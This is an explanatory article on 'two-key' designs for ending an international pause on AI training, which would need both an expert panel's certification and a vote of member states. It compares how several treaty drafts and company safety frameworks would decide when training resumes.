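# Requiring both technical certification and a political vote to resume AI training

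## What is a two-key design for resuming AI training?

A two-key design is a rule for ending an international halt on training powerful AI systems. An independent panel of experts must first certify that the agreed conditions for restarting hold, and the member states must then vote to restart. If either declines, the halt continues. The name recalls bank vaults and missile silos, where two people have to turn separate keys. No treaty halting AI training is in force.

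### Training runs and limits on computing power

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They put a very large body of data through an automated process that adjusts the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine what it does. The whole process, from blank model to finished one, is called a training run, and the later use of the finished model is called inference.

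A halt on training can let people keep using existing models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit. The treaty is meant to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, because once such a model exists, governments also have to control its use.

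Somebody then has to decide which training runs are too big. Ideally the limit would depend on how dangerous the resulting model would be, but Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous one. The amount of computation used in training is a stand-in that inspectors can count. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. A FLOP limit caps the total number of these steps in a run, regardless of how fast the chips perform them. The largest runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come from a handful of suppliers.

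The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If the trend continued, training a model as capable as DeepSeek-R1 would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP after roughly fifteen months.

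So a fixed limit loosens in practice, which is why the draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that without such a restriction, a cap on computing power does not really pause AI development, since better data and algorithms keep advancing it.

A limit could also use a measure other than FLOP. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, which any limit would bind. A researcher at the evaluation group METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, was unsure that perplexity is exactly the right metric but thought it much better than computing power alone, because so much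 recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. FLOP still has one practical advantage, because inspectors can check the planned total before a run begins, whereas they can measure perplexity only once a model at least partly exists.

### The pause and its resumption conditions

Here, a pause means an agreed halt to training AI systems above a set limit, usually on computing power. The resumption conditions are the requirements that must be met before the states lift or loosen the pause. Negotiators can write them into the agreement at the start or adopt them later. Scher and colleagues suggest several possible conditions, including a track record of several years of researchers solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

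Training can resume in stages. Finke describes a series of gradual increases in the limit, each tied to a "relaxation condition", and uses "termination condition" only for one that ends the agreement permanently. The expert panel and the member states would then have to make a new decision for each increase.

The most useful conditions for resuming training are also the hardest to check. A rule that training may restart after two years without a serious AI accident would be fairly easy to apply, but it would provide little evidence about systems that nobody has trained yet. Finke also warns that someone who wanted to prolong the pause could stage an accident. A rule that alignment methods must work on the next generation of models is much more relevant, but no instrument can measure whether they will. Someone has to judge the evidence, and a two-key design is one way to assign that responsibility.

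### One request, from application to vote

Suppose forty states have agreed to pause AI training above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company in one of them believes it can now train safely at ten times that scale. Its government applies to raise the limit to 10²⁵ FLOP for everybody and attaches evidence on each resumption condition: test results from existing models, a plan for guarding the new weights against theft, and an explanation of how the company would detect problems during training and stop.

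The application goes first to the technical panel, the independent expert body that judges whether the conditions hold. The panel can ask for more evidence or run its own tests. It considers only the conditions in the agreement, not whether a higher limit would be good for the economy or favour one member over another. If the evidence is insufficient, the panel refuses the application and gives reasons, and the process stops until someone submits a better one. If the evidence is sufficient, the panel issues a certificate, its formal finding that the applicant has met the resumption conditions.

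Once the panel issues the certificate, the political body, a council or assembly of member states, can vote on whether to resume training. The treaty might require a simple majority or a qualified majority, which is any higher threshold. The European Union's qualified majority is 55% of member states, representing 65% of the population. Among forty states, the 55% requirement would mean twenty-two votes. Delegates who doubt the panel's reasoning might also have the right to send the finding back for reconsideration, which is called remittal.

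The limit rises if enough states vote for the proposal and stays where it is if they vote it down. If they do neither, because they are deadlocked or nobody wants to call the vote, the treaty's default applies, which in a two-key design is that the pause continues.

| | States in favour | States against or deadlocked |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel certifies** | Training resumes | Pause continues, although the panel found the conditions met |
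| **Panel refuses** | Pause continues, although the states want to resume | Pause continues |

In the lower row the states never hold a binding vote, so "in favour" there means enough of them would have voted to resume.

The difficult cases are those in which the panel and the states disagree. If the panel certifies but the states refuse, the result may be a false hold, in which training stays halted although the conditions for resuming are in fact met. The states may still have sound reasons for refusing, such as fear of mass unemployment, that the panel had no mandate to consider. If the states want to resume but the panel refuses to certify, its refusal is meant to prevent a false resumption, in which training restarts although the conditions are not met. But the panel can make mistakes, and a mistaken refusal also produces a false hold.

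Governments can override a certificate, meaning act against the panel's finding, by voting no. The treaty gives them no lawful way to override a refusal, so a majority that badly wanted to resume training would have to amend the treaty, change the panel's membership, or leave the treaty.

### Four legal effects of an expert finding

Governments take expert advice on many questions without giving the experts the power to block a decision. The possible arrangements differ in the legal effect of the experts' finding, so the same hypothetical request to resume training would fare differently under each.

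The panel's opinion has the least effect when it is advisory. The political body must consider it but may depart from it, so the forty states could raise the limit to 10²⁵ over the panel's objection, perhaps after publicly explaining why. The European Union's procedure for medicines formally begins this way, with an opinion from a scientific committee and a decision by the European Commission.

A technical finding can instead be a precondition for the vote. The political body cannot approve resumption without a certificate, but it can still refuse after one is issued. This is a two-key design in the strict sense, and the only one of the four arrangements that always requires both a certificate and a favourable vote.

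Under another arrangement, the panel's finding becomes binding after a fixed period, say sixty days, unless enough member states vote to block it. The states can still block the finding, but they have to organise themselves to do so, and if they deadlock, it takes effect.

Finally, a treaty can make the certificate sufficient by itself. The states would agree on the conditions when they sign and leave the rest to the panel, without a vote.

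| Effect of the finding | Panel certifies, states deadlock | Panel refuses, most states want to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Pause continues | Training resumes if the vote reaches the threshold |
| Precondition for the vote | Pause continues | Pause continues |
| Binding unless the states object | Training resumes | Pause continues unless enough states object |
| Sufficient by itself | Training resumes | Pause continues |

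Only the strict two-key design is sure to keep the pause in place in both situations. It is therefore the most cautious of the four designs, but also the most likely to prolong a pause after the reason for it has gone. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how much worse it would be to resume training wrongly than to stay paused wrongly.

### Why anyone would want both

The best-known demand for a double test is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, released on 22 October 2025. The statement is thirty words long (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*), and its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks,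 until two conditions are met. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the second is "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*).

Each condition covers something that the other leaves out. Scientists could agree that a system is controllable while most people still do not want it built, or the public could accept a system that scientists think nobody can control. Finke's reasons are more diplomatic. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the letter of any condition regardless of its purpose, which is a reason for having independent experts who can examine more than the paperwork. Governments may weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the experts, or may be more or less cautious than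 they are. If a council of experts could bind governments anyway, some would see a loss of sovereignty and be less likely to sign an agreement.

A two-key treaty would still only roughly implement the statement, which names no body to judge either condition. The statement also does not specify who counts as a scientist, how broad a consensus has to be, or whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament would establish public support. A vote of member states is at best a proxy for public buy-in, since governments often do things that their voters dislike. The institute's own polling found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This shows support for the scientific condition but is not evidence about the public buy-in condition.

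The statement is also narrower than a pause on all training above a FLOP limit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, wrote that it only proposed requiring adequate safety measures and was not "a moratorium in the usual sense".

The statement's lack of procedural detail drew immediate criticism, which Mowshowitz records in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. He objected to the promise to lift the ban once someone had shown superintelligence to be safe, because he could not see how existing research would continue in the meantime. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour is far easier to regulate. Daniel Kokotajlo,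 a former OpenAI researcher who signed the statement, agreed that it was not a detailed policy proposal and that much work remained.

Tegmark's defence is a good one for a declaration of principle, but it doesn't help the drafters of a treaty, who have to specify who decides. Ball and others also feared that any real ban would need a global organisation with almost unchecked power. A two-key design only partly addresses this fear. Neither the panel nor the council could restart training alone, but either could keep it halted alone, which is the power the critics had in mind.

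### Where things stand

As of early December 2026, the limits on frontier AI development are mostly promises. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord that the White House published on 29 September, but *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its contents as voluntary commitments. Pachocki has suggested that developers agree on capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. This would be a pause with a condition for resuming, but with nobody appointed to judge whether the condition had been met. *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026) welcomes the idea and asks whether the companies, governments or an independent body would monitor compliance.

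In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately, and asked the United States government to support an international effort to build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Lifland (2026) quotes this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and would rather pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international deal.

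Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. Negotiators also could not copy criteria for ending the treaty from an older one. Finke reviewed the main agreements on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none that sets criteria for its own end. Instead, they mostly contain rules for a state that wants to leave early.

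## Who would end the pause under current AI proposals?

AI treaty proposals describe in some detail how a pause would begin and how inspectors would enforce it, but they give much less detail about how it would end. Four proposals contain enough procedure to compare, and none is a complete two-key design. If the parties could not agree on whether to end the pause, two drafts by opponents of superintelligence would mostly continue it, Finke's plan would let it expire, and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty has no rule.

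### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025. It sets up a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor the training runs that remain legal and test the resulting models. An Executive Council would oversee this body, with the United States and China as its first two members. Other powerful states could join later, although MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a plain-language guide to the draft, says the Council might stay at two. The drafters kept it small because no agreement would work without these two countries, and because a coalition can change its rules faster when fewer governments must agree.

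The earlier example had forty states and a request to raise the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, proposes the change, and either the United States or China can veto it. The other thirty-eight states have no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its debates, and any of them may recommend an amendment, but the Council need not adopt it.

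The draft is less clear about what happens if one of the two governments neither approves nor objects. Article III requires consensus for every "proactive" decision of the Council, which suggests that the limit would stay where it is if Beijing said nothing. But Article XIV lets the technical body change definitions itself, subject to the Council's veto, and could also be read to mean that the higher limit takes effect unless somebody objects. Negotiators would have to settle this, since a government can easily stay silent for months when its ministries disagree.

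The United States and China can also bypass the technical body altogether. The 10²⁴ limit is in Article II of the agreement, and an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, so the two governments could raise the limit even if the technical body had advised against it. They also appoint the Director-General and can recall one who gets in their way. The draft does in a sense require two approvals, but both are political because they come from the two governments.

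Scher and colleagues present the consensus rule as a defence against short-term pressure to relax the limits. The rule works well when only one government is under pressure, but much less well when both are under the same pressure. Scher and colleagues describe how that might happen. Leaders could come to fear that a secret project will build superintelligence despite the agreement, and weigh that risk against abandoning the agreement and building it themselves. A technical finding that the conditions for safe training had not been met would be most useful at that moment, but the draft would let the two governments ignore it.

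#### Emergency changes and halted runs

The Director-General can change the limits alone only if waiting would create a security risk. He or she can then change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of forbidden research with immediate effect. The change lasts thirty days and then needs the Council's approval. The text does not restrict this power to tightening the limits, though there are probably few emergencies in which allowing more training would be the safe response.

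Suppose researchers discover a method that makes training ten times more efficient, and the Director-General cuts the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP the same day. If China approves the cut and the United States does not, the limit returns to 10²⁴ on day thirty-one. Deadlock preserves the old limit, which is the cautious outcome when somebody wants to loosen the pause but can be dangerous when somebody wants to tighten it.

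Separate rules apply to restarting a single run. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities in a model, the technical body can order the developer to stop until the body considers the run safe. A state that discovers a run above the legal limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. Neither case requires a vote, so the technical body's finding is nearly sufficient by itself, although each Council member has a general power to veto the body's decisions.

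The clause on oversized runs seems to let the technical body approve something that the rest of the agreement bans. The draft makes a more deliberate exception for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. If the Director-General considers them safe, they may go above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, again subject to a veto. Ordinary runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP face a stricter requirement, because they need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector who are physically present at the facility.

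#### What would count as the end

Raising the main limit would lift only part of the pause. The draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only training methods on an approved list, so a company with permission to train at 10²⁵ FLOP might still have to use old methods. The draft also bans some research into better algorithms and chips at any scale. Article I forbids developing superintelligence by any means, so legalizing it would require an amendment, whatever the FLOP limits.

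None of the articles specifies what the technical body must find before it proposes a higher limit. Under Article XIII, its staff can test new models to see whether the limits need revising. These tests would produce useful evidence, but the article sets no standard for judging it. Scher and colleagues discuss possible conditions for resumption only outside the treaty text. Besides the track record in alignment research, they suggest a consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project for further development. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or concentration of power.

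An appendix divides the whole process into six stages. The fifth is to solve the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence, and the sixth is to implement the solutions. The appendix presents this as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation, and it does not specify who would decide that the world had moved from stage five to stage six.

The agreement has no end date. A review conference of all the parties would meet every three years to assess whether the agreement is achieving its purposes, but it would have no power to change anything. A state could withdraw after twelve months' notice, but this would not allow it to lawfully resume training on its own. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it withdrew, other states could still act against it, with military force as a last resort, if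 there were credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

### The treaty draft published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

An earlier version of this text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Much of the wording is the same, but the earlier version gives the decision to a larger council that votes. Its drafters acknowledge that they are not policymakers and are not well versed in international law.

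The draft creates an International Superintelligence Agency, modelled on the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. Its Executive Council has fifteen members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council always have a seat, and ten states are elected from different regions for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

The agency's Technical Secretariat must first propose an increase in the training limit. The Council then tries to reach consensus on the proposal. If it hasn't after 24 hours, it votes. The proposal passes with a majority of the members present and voting, so a tie leaves the limit unchanged. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to raise the limit for the whole world, even if the United States and China both oppose it.

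This is the closest of the four proposals to a two-key design, since the ordinary route to a higher limit needs both a technical proposal and a vote. But the technical proposal doesn't certify that conditions for resuming have been met, because this draft doesn't set any either. The Council can also replace the Director-General by a two-thirds majority, so ten states determined to resume could appoint someone more willing to make the proposal and then vote it through.

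Under Article IV of the book's draft, the Council needs two thirds of its votes to exempt a particular activity, such as medical AI or a safety evaluation, from the 10²⁴ limit, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everybody. This makes it harder to exempt one hospital project than to loosen the pause worldwide, which is almost certainly unintended.

The rules on amendments have a similar problem. Under *Article XIV*, a third of the member states must put a change to the main text on the agenda, and every member state must then accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a state rejects it within ninety days. The stated purpose of this rigidity is to protect against short-term pressure to relax the thresholds. But the same article lets the Secretariat and a Council majority change technical definitions, including the thresholds, without an amendment.

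For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer may go ahead if the agency does not respond to its report within thirty days. The agency can extend this period as often as it likes by giving notice, and governments can appeal against excessive delay. The MIRI draft dropped approval by default and requires the two inspectors' written approval, so a slow official would hold up training.

The later version probably moved from votes to vetoes to persuade the most powerful states to join. Scher and colleagues expect those states to join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests, and neither the United States nor China would readily let six other governments decide when its rival may train a stronger model. But with a veto, one government can keep the pause in place for as long as it wants, regardless of the evidence or what the rest of the world thinks.

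### Finke's five-year term

Finke's survey of older treaties found none that set criteria for its own end, but it records how several ended. START, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, had a term of fifteen years and could continue for another five if both sides agreed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships for about fourteen years, after which any signatory could end it for everybody with two years' notice and no explanation, as Japan eventually did.

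Other treaties have no end date but let a state withdraw because of "extraordinary events". The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind. It said it was leaving again in 2003, but many members still do not accept that it has left.

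In each case the treaty expired or a government decided to leave. If an AI agreement copied these treaties, the pause would probably end for reasons that had little to do with whether training had become safe. Finke quotes a fallback rule from general treaty law that allows the parties to end any treaty at any time if all of them consent. A pause without an exit clause would therefore not be legally permanent, but any one party could keep it in force by refusing consent.

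Finke's own recommendation assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO, with a limit on training computation much like MIRI's. The agreement would last five years. At the start, the states would set up a new organisation, which would use that time to develop and propose conditions for resuming training. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and Finke doubts that a single expert forecast of the overall risk would be an acceptable substitute. The conditions would apply only after the states accepted them.

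Finke's model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members knew too little to commit to specific measures and agreed to research them first. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would impose the restrictions at once and postpone only the decision about how to lift them. A few years of experience with the pause might also show how the restrictions affect safety research, which a treaty's drafters cannot know in advance.

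Unlike in a standard two-key design, the states vote on the conditions before the organisation judges whether they hold. Finke mentions no further vote at that later stage. The advantage is that governments would have to commit to a standard before they knew which company was about to meet it. But they would also be bound by it if it turned out to be badly written or if an unforeseen danger appeared.

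If the states cannot agree on conditions within five years, they may agree to extend the pause by two years or to terminate it. Finke does not say what happens if they cannot agree on that either, but an agreement with a five-year term would presumably end. So a deadlock would end the pause under Finke's proposal, whereas it would keep the pause going under a two-key design. A state that wanted training to resume could reject every set of conditions, refuse an extension and wait for the agreement to expire.

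Finke recognises part of this danger. If developers were confident the states would not renew the agreement, they could spend its last years preparing to expand, and lobbyists could organise around the fixed date. Finke therefore rates a plain time limit as easy to verify but poor at tracking the actual risk. The proposed organisation is meant to correct this weakness, but it can do so only if the states accept its conditions. To make acceptance easier, Finke would allow a version in which only some designated states have to agree.

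States could also withdraw on four months' notice by citing extraordinary events, compared with twelve months in the MIRI draft. Finke based the period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly acquires enough chips to catch up. Builders have finished a frontier data centre in about four months, so members would have time to respond before that country was ready. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

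### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The proposals so far begin with a general limit and then address when to lift it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would let developers train large models until somebody finds a problem. The treaty relies on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. The institutes would set a threshold of training computation, and any developer above it would have to let them test the model at intervals during training. If the institutes determined that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its developer stopped.

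The treaty therefore has a rule for starting a pause but none for ending one. The institutes might end it, since they must be convinced that the model is acceptable. Or the government that ordered the developer to stop could let it resume, since the states "bear ultimate responsibility" for enforcement. The first reading leaves the decision to experts, while the second would let a government override them as soon as its own leading company complained.

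Having several institutes creates a further difficulty. Scholefield and colleagues report that an institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. If the American institute clears an American model and the Chinese institute does not believe the result, the treaty provides no way to settle whose finding counts.

A pause on this basis is also easier to start than to end. One alarming test result might be enough to show that a model is dangerous. Before training could restart, the institutes would have to be satisfied about every serious risk, including ones they had not thought to test for. The British institute has said that current evaluations cannot serve as a "certification" that a system is safe. The proposal would therefore also let institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that risks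 stay below a stated level. Some other dangerous industries already have to provide one.

Other plans that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed leave much the same gap. Miotti and Wasil propose a much lower limit of 10²¹ FLOP, which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review. Cass-Beggs and others would prohibit development above an unacceptable level of risk until adequate safety mechanisms are available, so when the prohibition ends would depend on who decides what is adequate.

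### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who makes the technical finding | Who votes | Majority | What happens on deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: raising the limit | Coalition Technical Body proposes the change; the Council can bypass it by amendment | Executive Council, at first the US and China | Consensus | Limit stays, unless silence counts as consent |
| Scher and colleagues: restarting one halted run | Coalition Technical Body approves | Nobody, but each Council member has a veto | None | Run stays halted until the technical body approves |
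| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*: raising the limit | Technical Secretariat proposes the change | Fifteen-member Executive Council | Simple majority of those voting | Limit stays |
| Finke | New organisation proposes conditions and judges whether they hold | Member states, on the conditions | All of them, or a designated group | Two-year extension if they agree to one; otherwise the pause apparently ends |
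| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes, for starting a pause | No rule | No rule | No rule |

### The objection that there is no exit plan

Critics of the two treaty drafts, including some who support strict controls on AI, object that the drafts have no exit plan. Under the drafts, they argue, governments would have to hold back one of the world's most valuable industries, possibly for decades, without knowing what would end the restrictions. Finke observes that early proposals naturally focused on restrictions, and that some people see the lack of agreement about an exit as a barrier to any deal.

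Dean Ball asked how research would continue during the ban called for in the Statement on Superintelligence, and his question applies to these drafts too. Alignment researchers learn a good deal by experimenting on capable models. If the limit keeps them on weaker models and the rules forbid some research into training methods, they could take much longer to build a long track record of solved problems. The exemption for safety evaluations helps a little, since it allows supervised work above the limit. But each exemption depends on the Director-General and can be vetoed, so a laboratory could not plan ten years of work around it.

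The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* deliberately omits a process for ending the pause. According to its closing note, a more ambitious treaty could unite members around a shared vision of how AI development might eventually continue and commit them to investing in it together, but this would be "an extra difficult step". The drafters argue that people who disagree about the future of AI can still agree to stop the race, and that governments could negotiate the rest separately during the pause.

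Scher and colleagues also say that nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially and still not be enough, so they wrote an agreement that could support a long halt even if leaders later decided a short one was enough. They are also sceptical of the most popular shortcut, having AI systems do the alignment research, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and a system strong enough to solve it may already be too dangerous to trust.

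This is a reasonable defence of leaving out the conditions for resuming training, but a weaker defence of leaving out the procedure. In 2025 nobody could have written a good technical test for alignment methods that did not exist yet, and trying to agree on one might well have made the negotiations fail. But a treaty can name the body that will judge the evidence, and set the required majority and the default outcome, before anyone knows what the evidence will look like, and Finke's plan does most of this in one paragraph.

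The critics also overstate their case a little. Both drafts have a working method for changing the limits, which the council could use if it received a convincing safety case. But neither draft obliges the council to consider such a case. A company with excellent evidence could not require the technical body to examine it or give reasons for rejecting it, and no government would ever have to vote.

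### What governments and companies proposed in late 2026

Politicians and executives discussed a milder measure than a pause. In September, Amodei called on AI developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, but Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* that they did not help work out the details.

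The second part of Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from November, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

The plan has roughly the parts of a two-key design, with outside testers and a government that can say no, but only within one country. Other states would have no part in a decision that might affect them just as much. The waiting period would end after a fixed time, without a certificate or a vote. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected even to this, calling the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

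On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. A technical panel could one day build on the independent checks. But the compact is not a plan to halt training, so it does not cover who would restart it.

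At the United Nations, the obstacle is the United States, which has the most advanced AI companies. Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that any UN role beyond discussion would depend on convincing the American government and its allies to take the organisation seriously. Oweke called that "an extremely uphill task", speaking just before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was due to brief the Security Council in the week of 21 September. The UN has a new scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments to discuss it, but the next chance to review their powers is in 2027 or 2028.

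This makes the MIRI draft's small council look more realistic than the book's larger one. An American government that distrusts the UN would probably not accept a council of fifteen members, ten of them elected by region, that could outvote it on national security. It might consider a council where it had a veto. Nighat Dad, who has served on the UN's scientific panel, said the brakes are in the hands of a few AI companies and the governments that host them.

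### Who decides inside the companies

For now, the companies themselves decide whether to go on after a worrying test result. Their published safety frameworks also separate technical findings from decisions, on a smaller scale. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI issued in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. The recommendation is only advisory. The company's leadership can approve it or override it in either direction, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

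The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives the final decision jointly to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities, and a company governance body must find it adequate before general release. Anthropic's arrangement most resembles a requirement for two separate approvals, but both people work for the company that wants to release the model.

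Finke wants the companies to develop these frameworks into something a treaty could use. They now mostly contain necessary conditions, meaning steps a company must complete before it releases a model. A treaty would need sufficient conditions, which would justify lifting the limit once a developer had met them. Saying that conditions are sufficient is a much stronger claim, and somebody would first have to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.

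## Can the safety question be separated from the political one?

A two-key design has a technical panel judge how much risk remains after a developer has taken every precaution, and has the member states decide how much risk people should accept. It relies on the first question being factual, while the second depends on what people value. Regulators and philosophers have argued for decades, mostly about toxic chemicals, over whether anyone can keep the two questions apart. Their arguments suggest that a panel can do so only in part, and only if governments have made several awkward decisions before the evidence arrives.

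### Why divide the work

If the forty states in the earlier example judged the evidence themselves, a delegate could agree that a model had passed its tests in return for a better supply of chips. Bargaining is a normal way to settle a trade dispute, but it doesn't make a model safer. The people who judge the evidence therefore need some independence from the negotiations, and enough job security to publish findings that their own governments dislike.

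Leaving the whole decision to the technical panel would be no better. A computer scientist may know more than any minister about the chance of an accident and still have no special insight into whether humanity should accept that risk in exchange for faster medical research. People who accept a risk on behalf of others should be accountable to them. Voters in at least some member states can remove their government, but they don't elect the panel.

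The division also makes it harder to pass on the blame. If the panel reported only how large the risk was, ministers could not claim that the science had forced them to resume training.

### The American experience with toxic chemicals

In the 1970s the United States passed many laws that let federal agencies restrict dangerous substances. Disputes over saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde followed, and critics suspected that the agencies' wish to regulate a chemical, or not to, was influencing their science. Some critics, including an industry group, wanted to move the scientific work out of the agencies. Congress ordered a study, and the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the American national academies of science and engineering, published it in 1983 as *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*.

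The committee that wrote it divided regulation into two activities. Risk assessment is working out from the available facts what harm a substance does, at what dose and to how many people, and how uncertain the answer is. Risk management is choosing among possible responses, based on that assessment and on engineering, economics and politics. The European Union's procedure for medicines follows a similar division.

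The committee wanted agencies to distinguish clearly between the two activities in their reasoning and documents, but it advised against assigning them to separate organisations. Assessors in a separate body would respond more slowly to regulators' needs, and the two groups would communicate less. The committee found no clear evidence that one administrative structure worked better than another. It thought the basic problem was that scientists knew too little about the hazards, which moving them to a different office would not change.

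This is awkward for a two-key design, which puts the two jobs in separate bodies. But the committee was considering agencies within one government. Forty states that distrust each other have a reason to separate the jobs that the committee didn't have to consider, because none of them will accept a finding that a rival controls. The point about knowledge still fully applies, since an independent panel won't know whether a superhuman system is under control if nobody knows how to tell.

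#### Policy choices inside the science

The committee also found that risk assessment involved judgement as well as science. The report's first chapter, *The Nature of Risk Assessment*, listed 25 points at which assessors must make a judgement to decide whether a chemical is hazardous, and another 13 in relating the dose to the harm. For example, they had to decide whether to count benign tumours in rats, only some of which would turn malignant. The science of the time did not settle this, and an assessor who counted them all was more likely to find that a chemical causes cancer.

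The choice of a mathematical model can matter even more. Scientists test chemicals on animals at high doses and then estimate the effects of the much lower doses that people encounter. The chapter cites a calculation of how much of one nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound, would give cancer to one rat in a million. Three models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. The highest figure is ninety times the lowest, yet such models often fit the experimental data about equally well. A minister who saw only the final number would not know that it depended on the choice of model.

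The committee called these choices "risk assessment policy". It recommended making them in advance, in written inference guidelines that specify which method assessors will use when the data are insufficient. Assessors could still consider unusual evidence in a particular case. The guidelines would make it harder for an agency to choose cautious assumptions for chemicals it wanted to ban and relaxed ones for those it wanted to leave alone.

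#### The 1996 revision

In *Understanding Risk* (1996), a later National Academies committee softened the division. It still thought the distinction useful for protecting scientists from political pressure. But it rejected a strict sequence in which experts finish their analysis and then hand it to the decision-makers, because the experts may have answered the wrong question. It wanted scientists, officials and the people affected to decide together, at the start, what needed studying.

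One of its examples was the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The government spent heavily on studying whether the site would leak, and many technical experts came to think it potentially acceptable. Most Nevadans remained unconvinced. Some opponents asked why a state that had no nuclear power plants and already hosted the national nuclear test site should take everyone else's waste, which the leakage studies could not answer.

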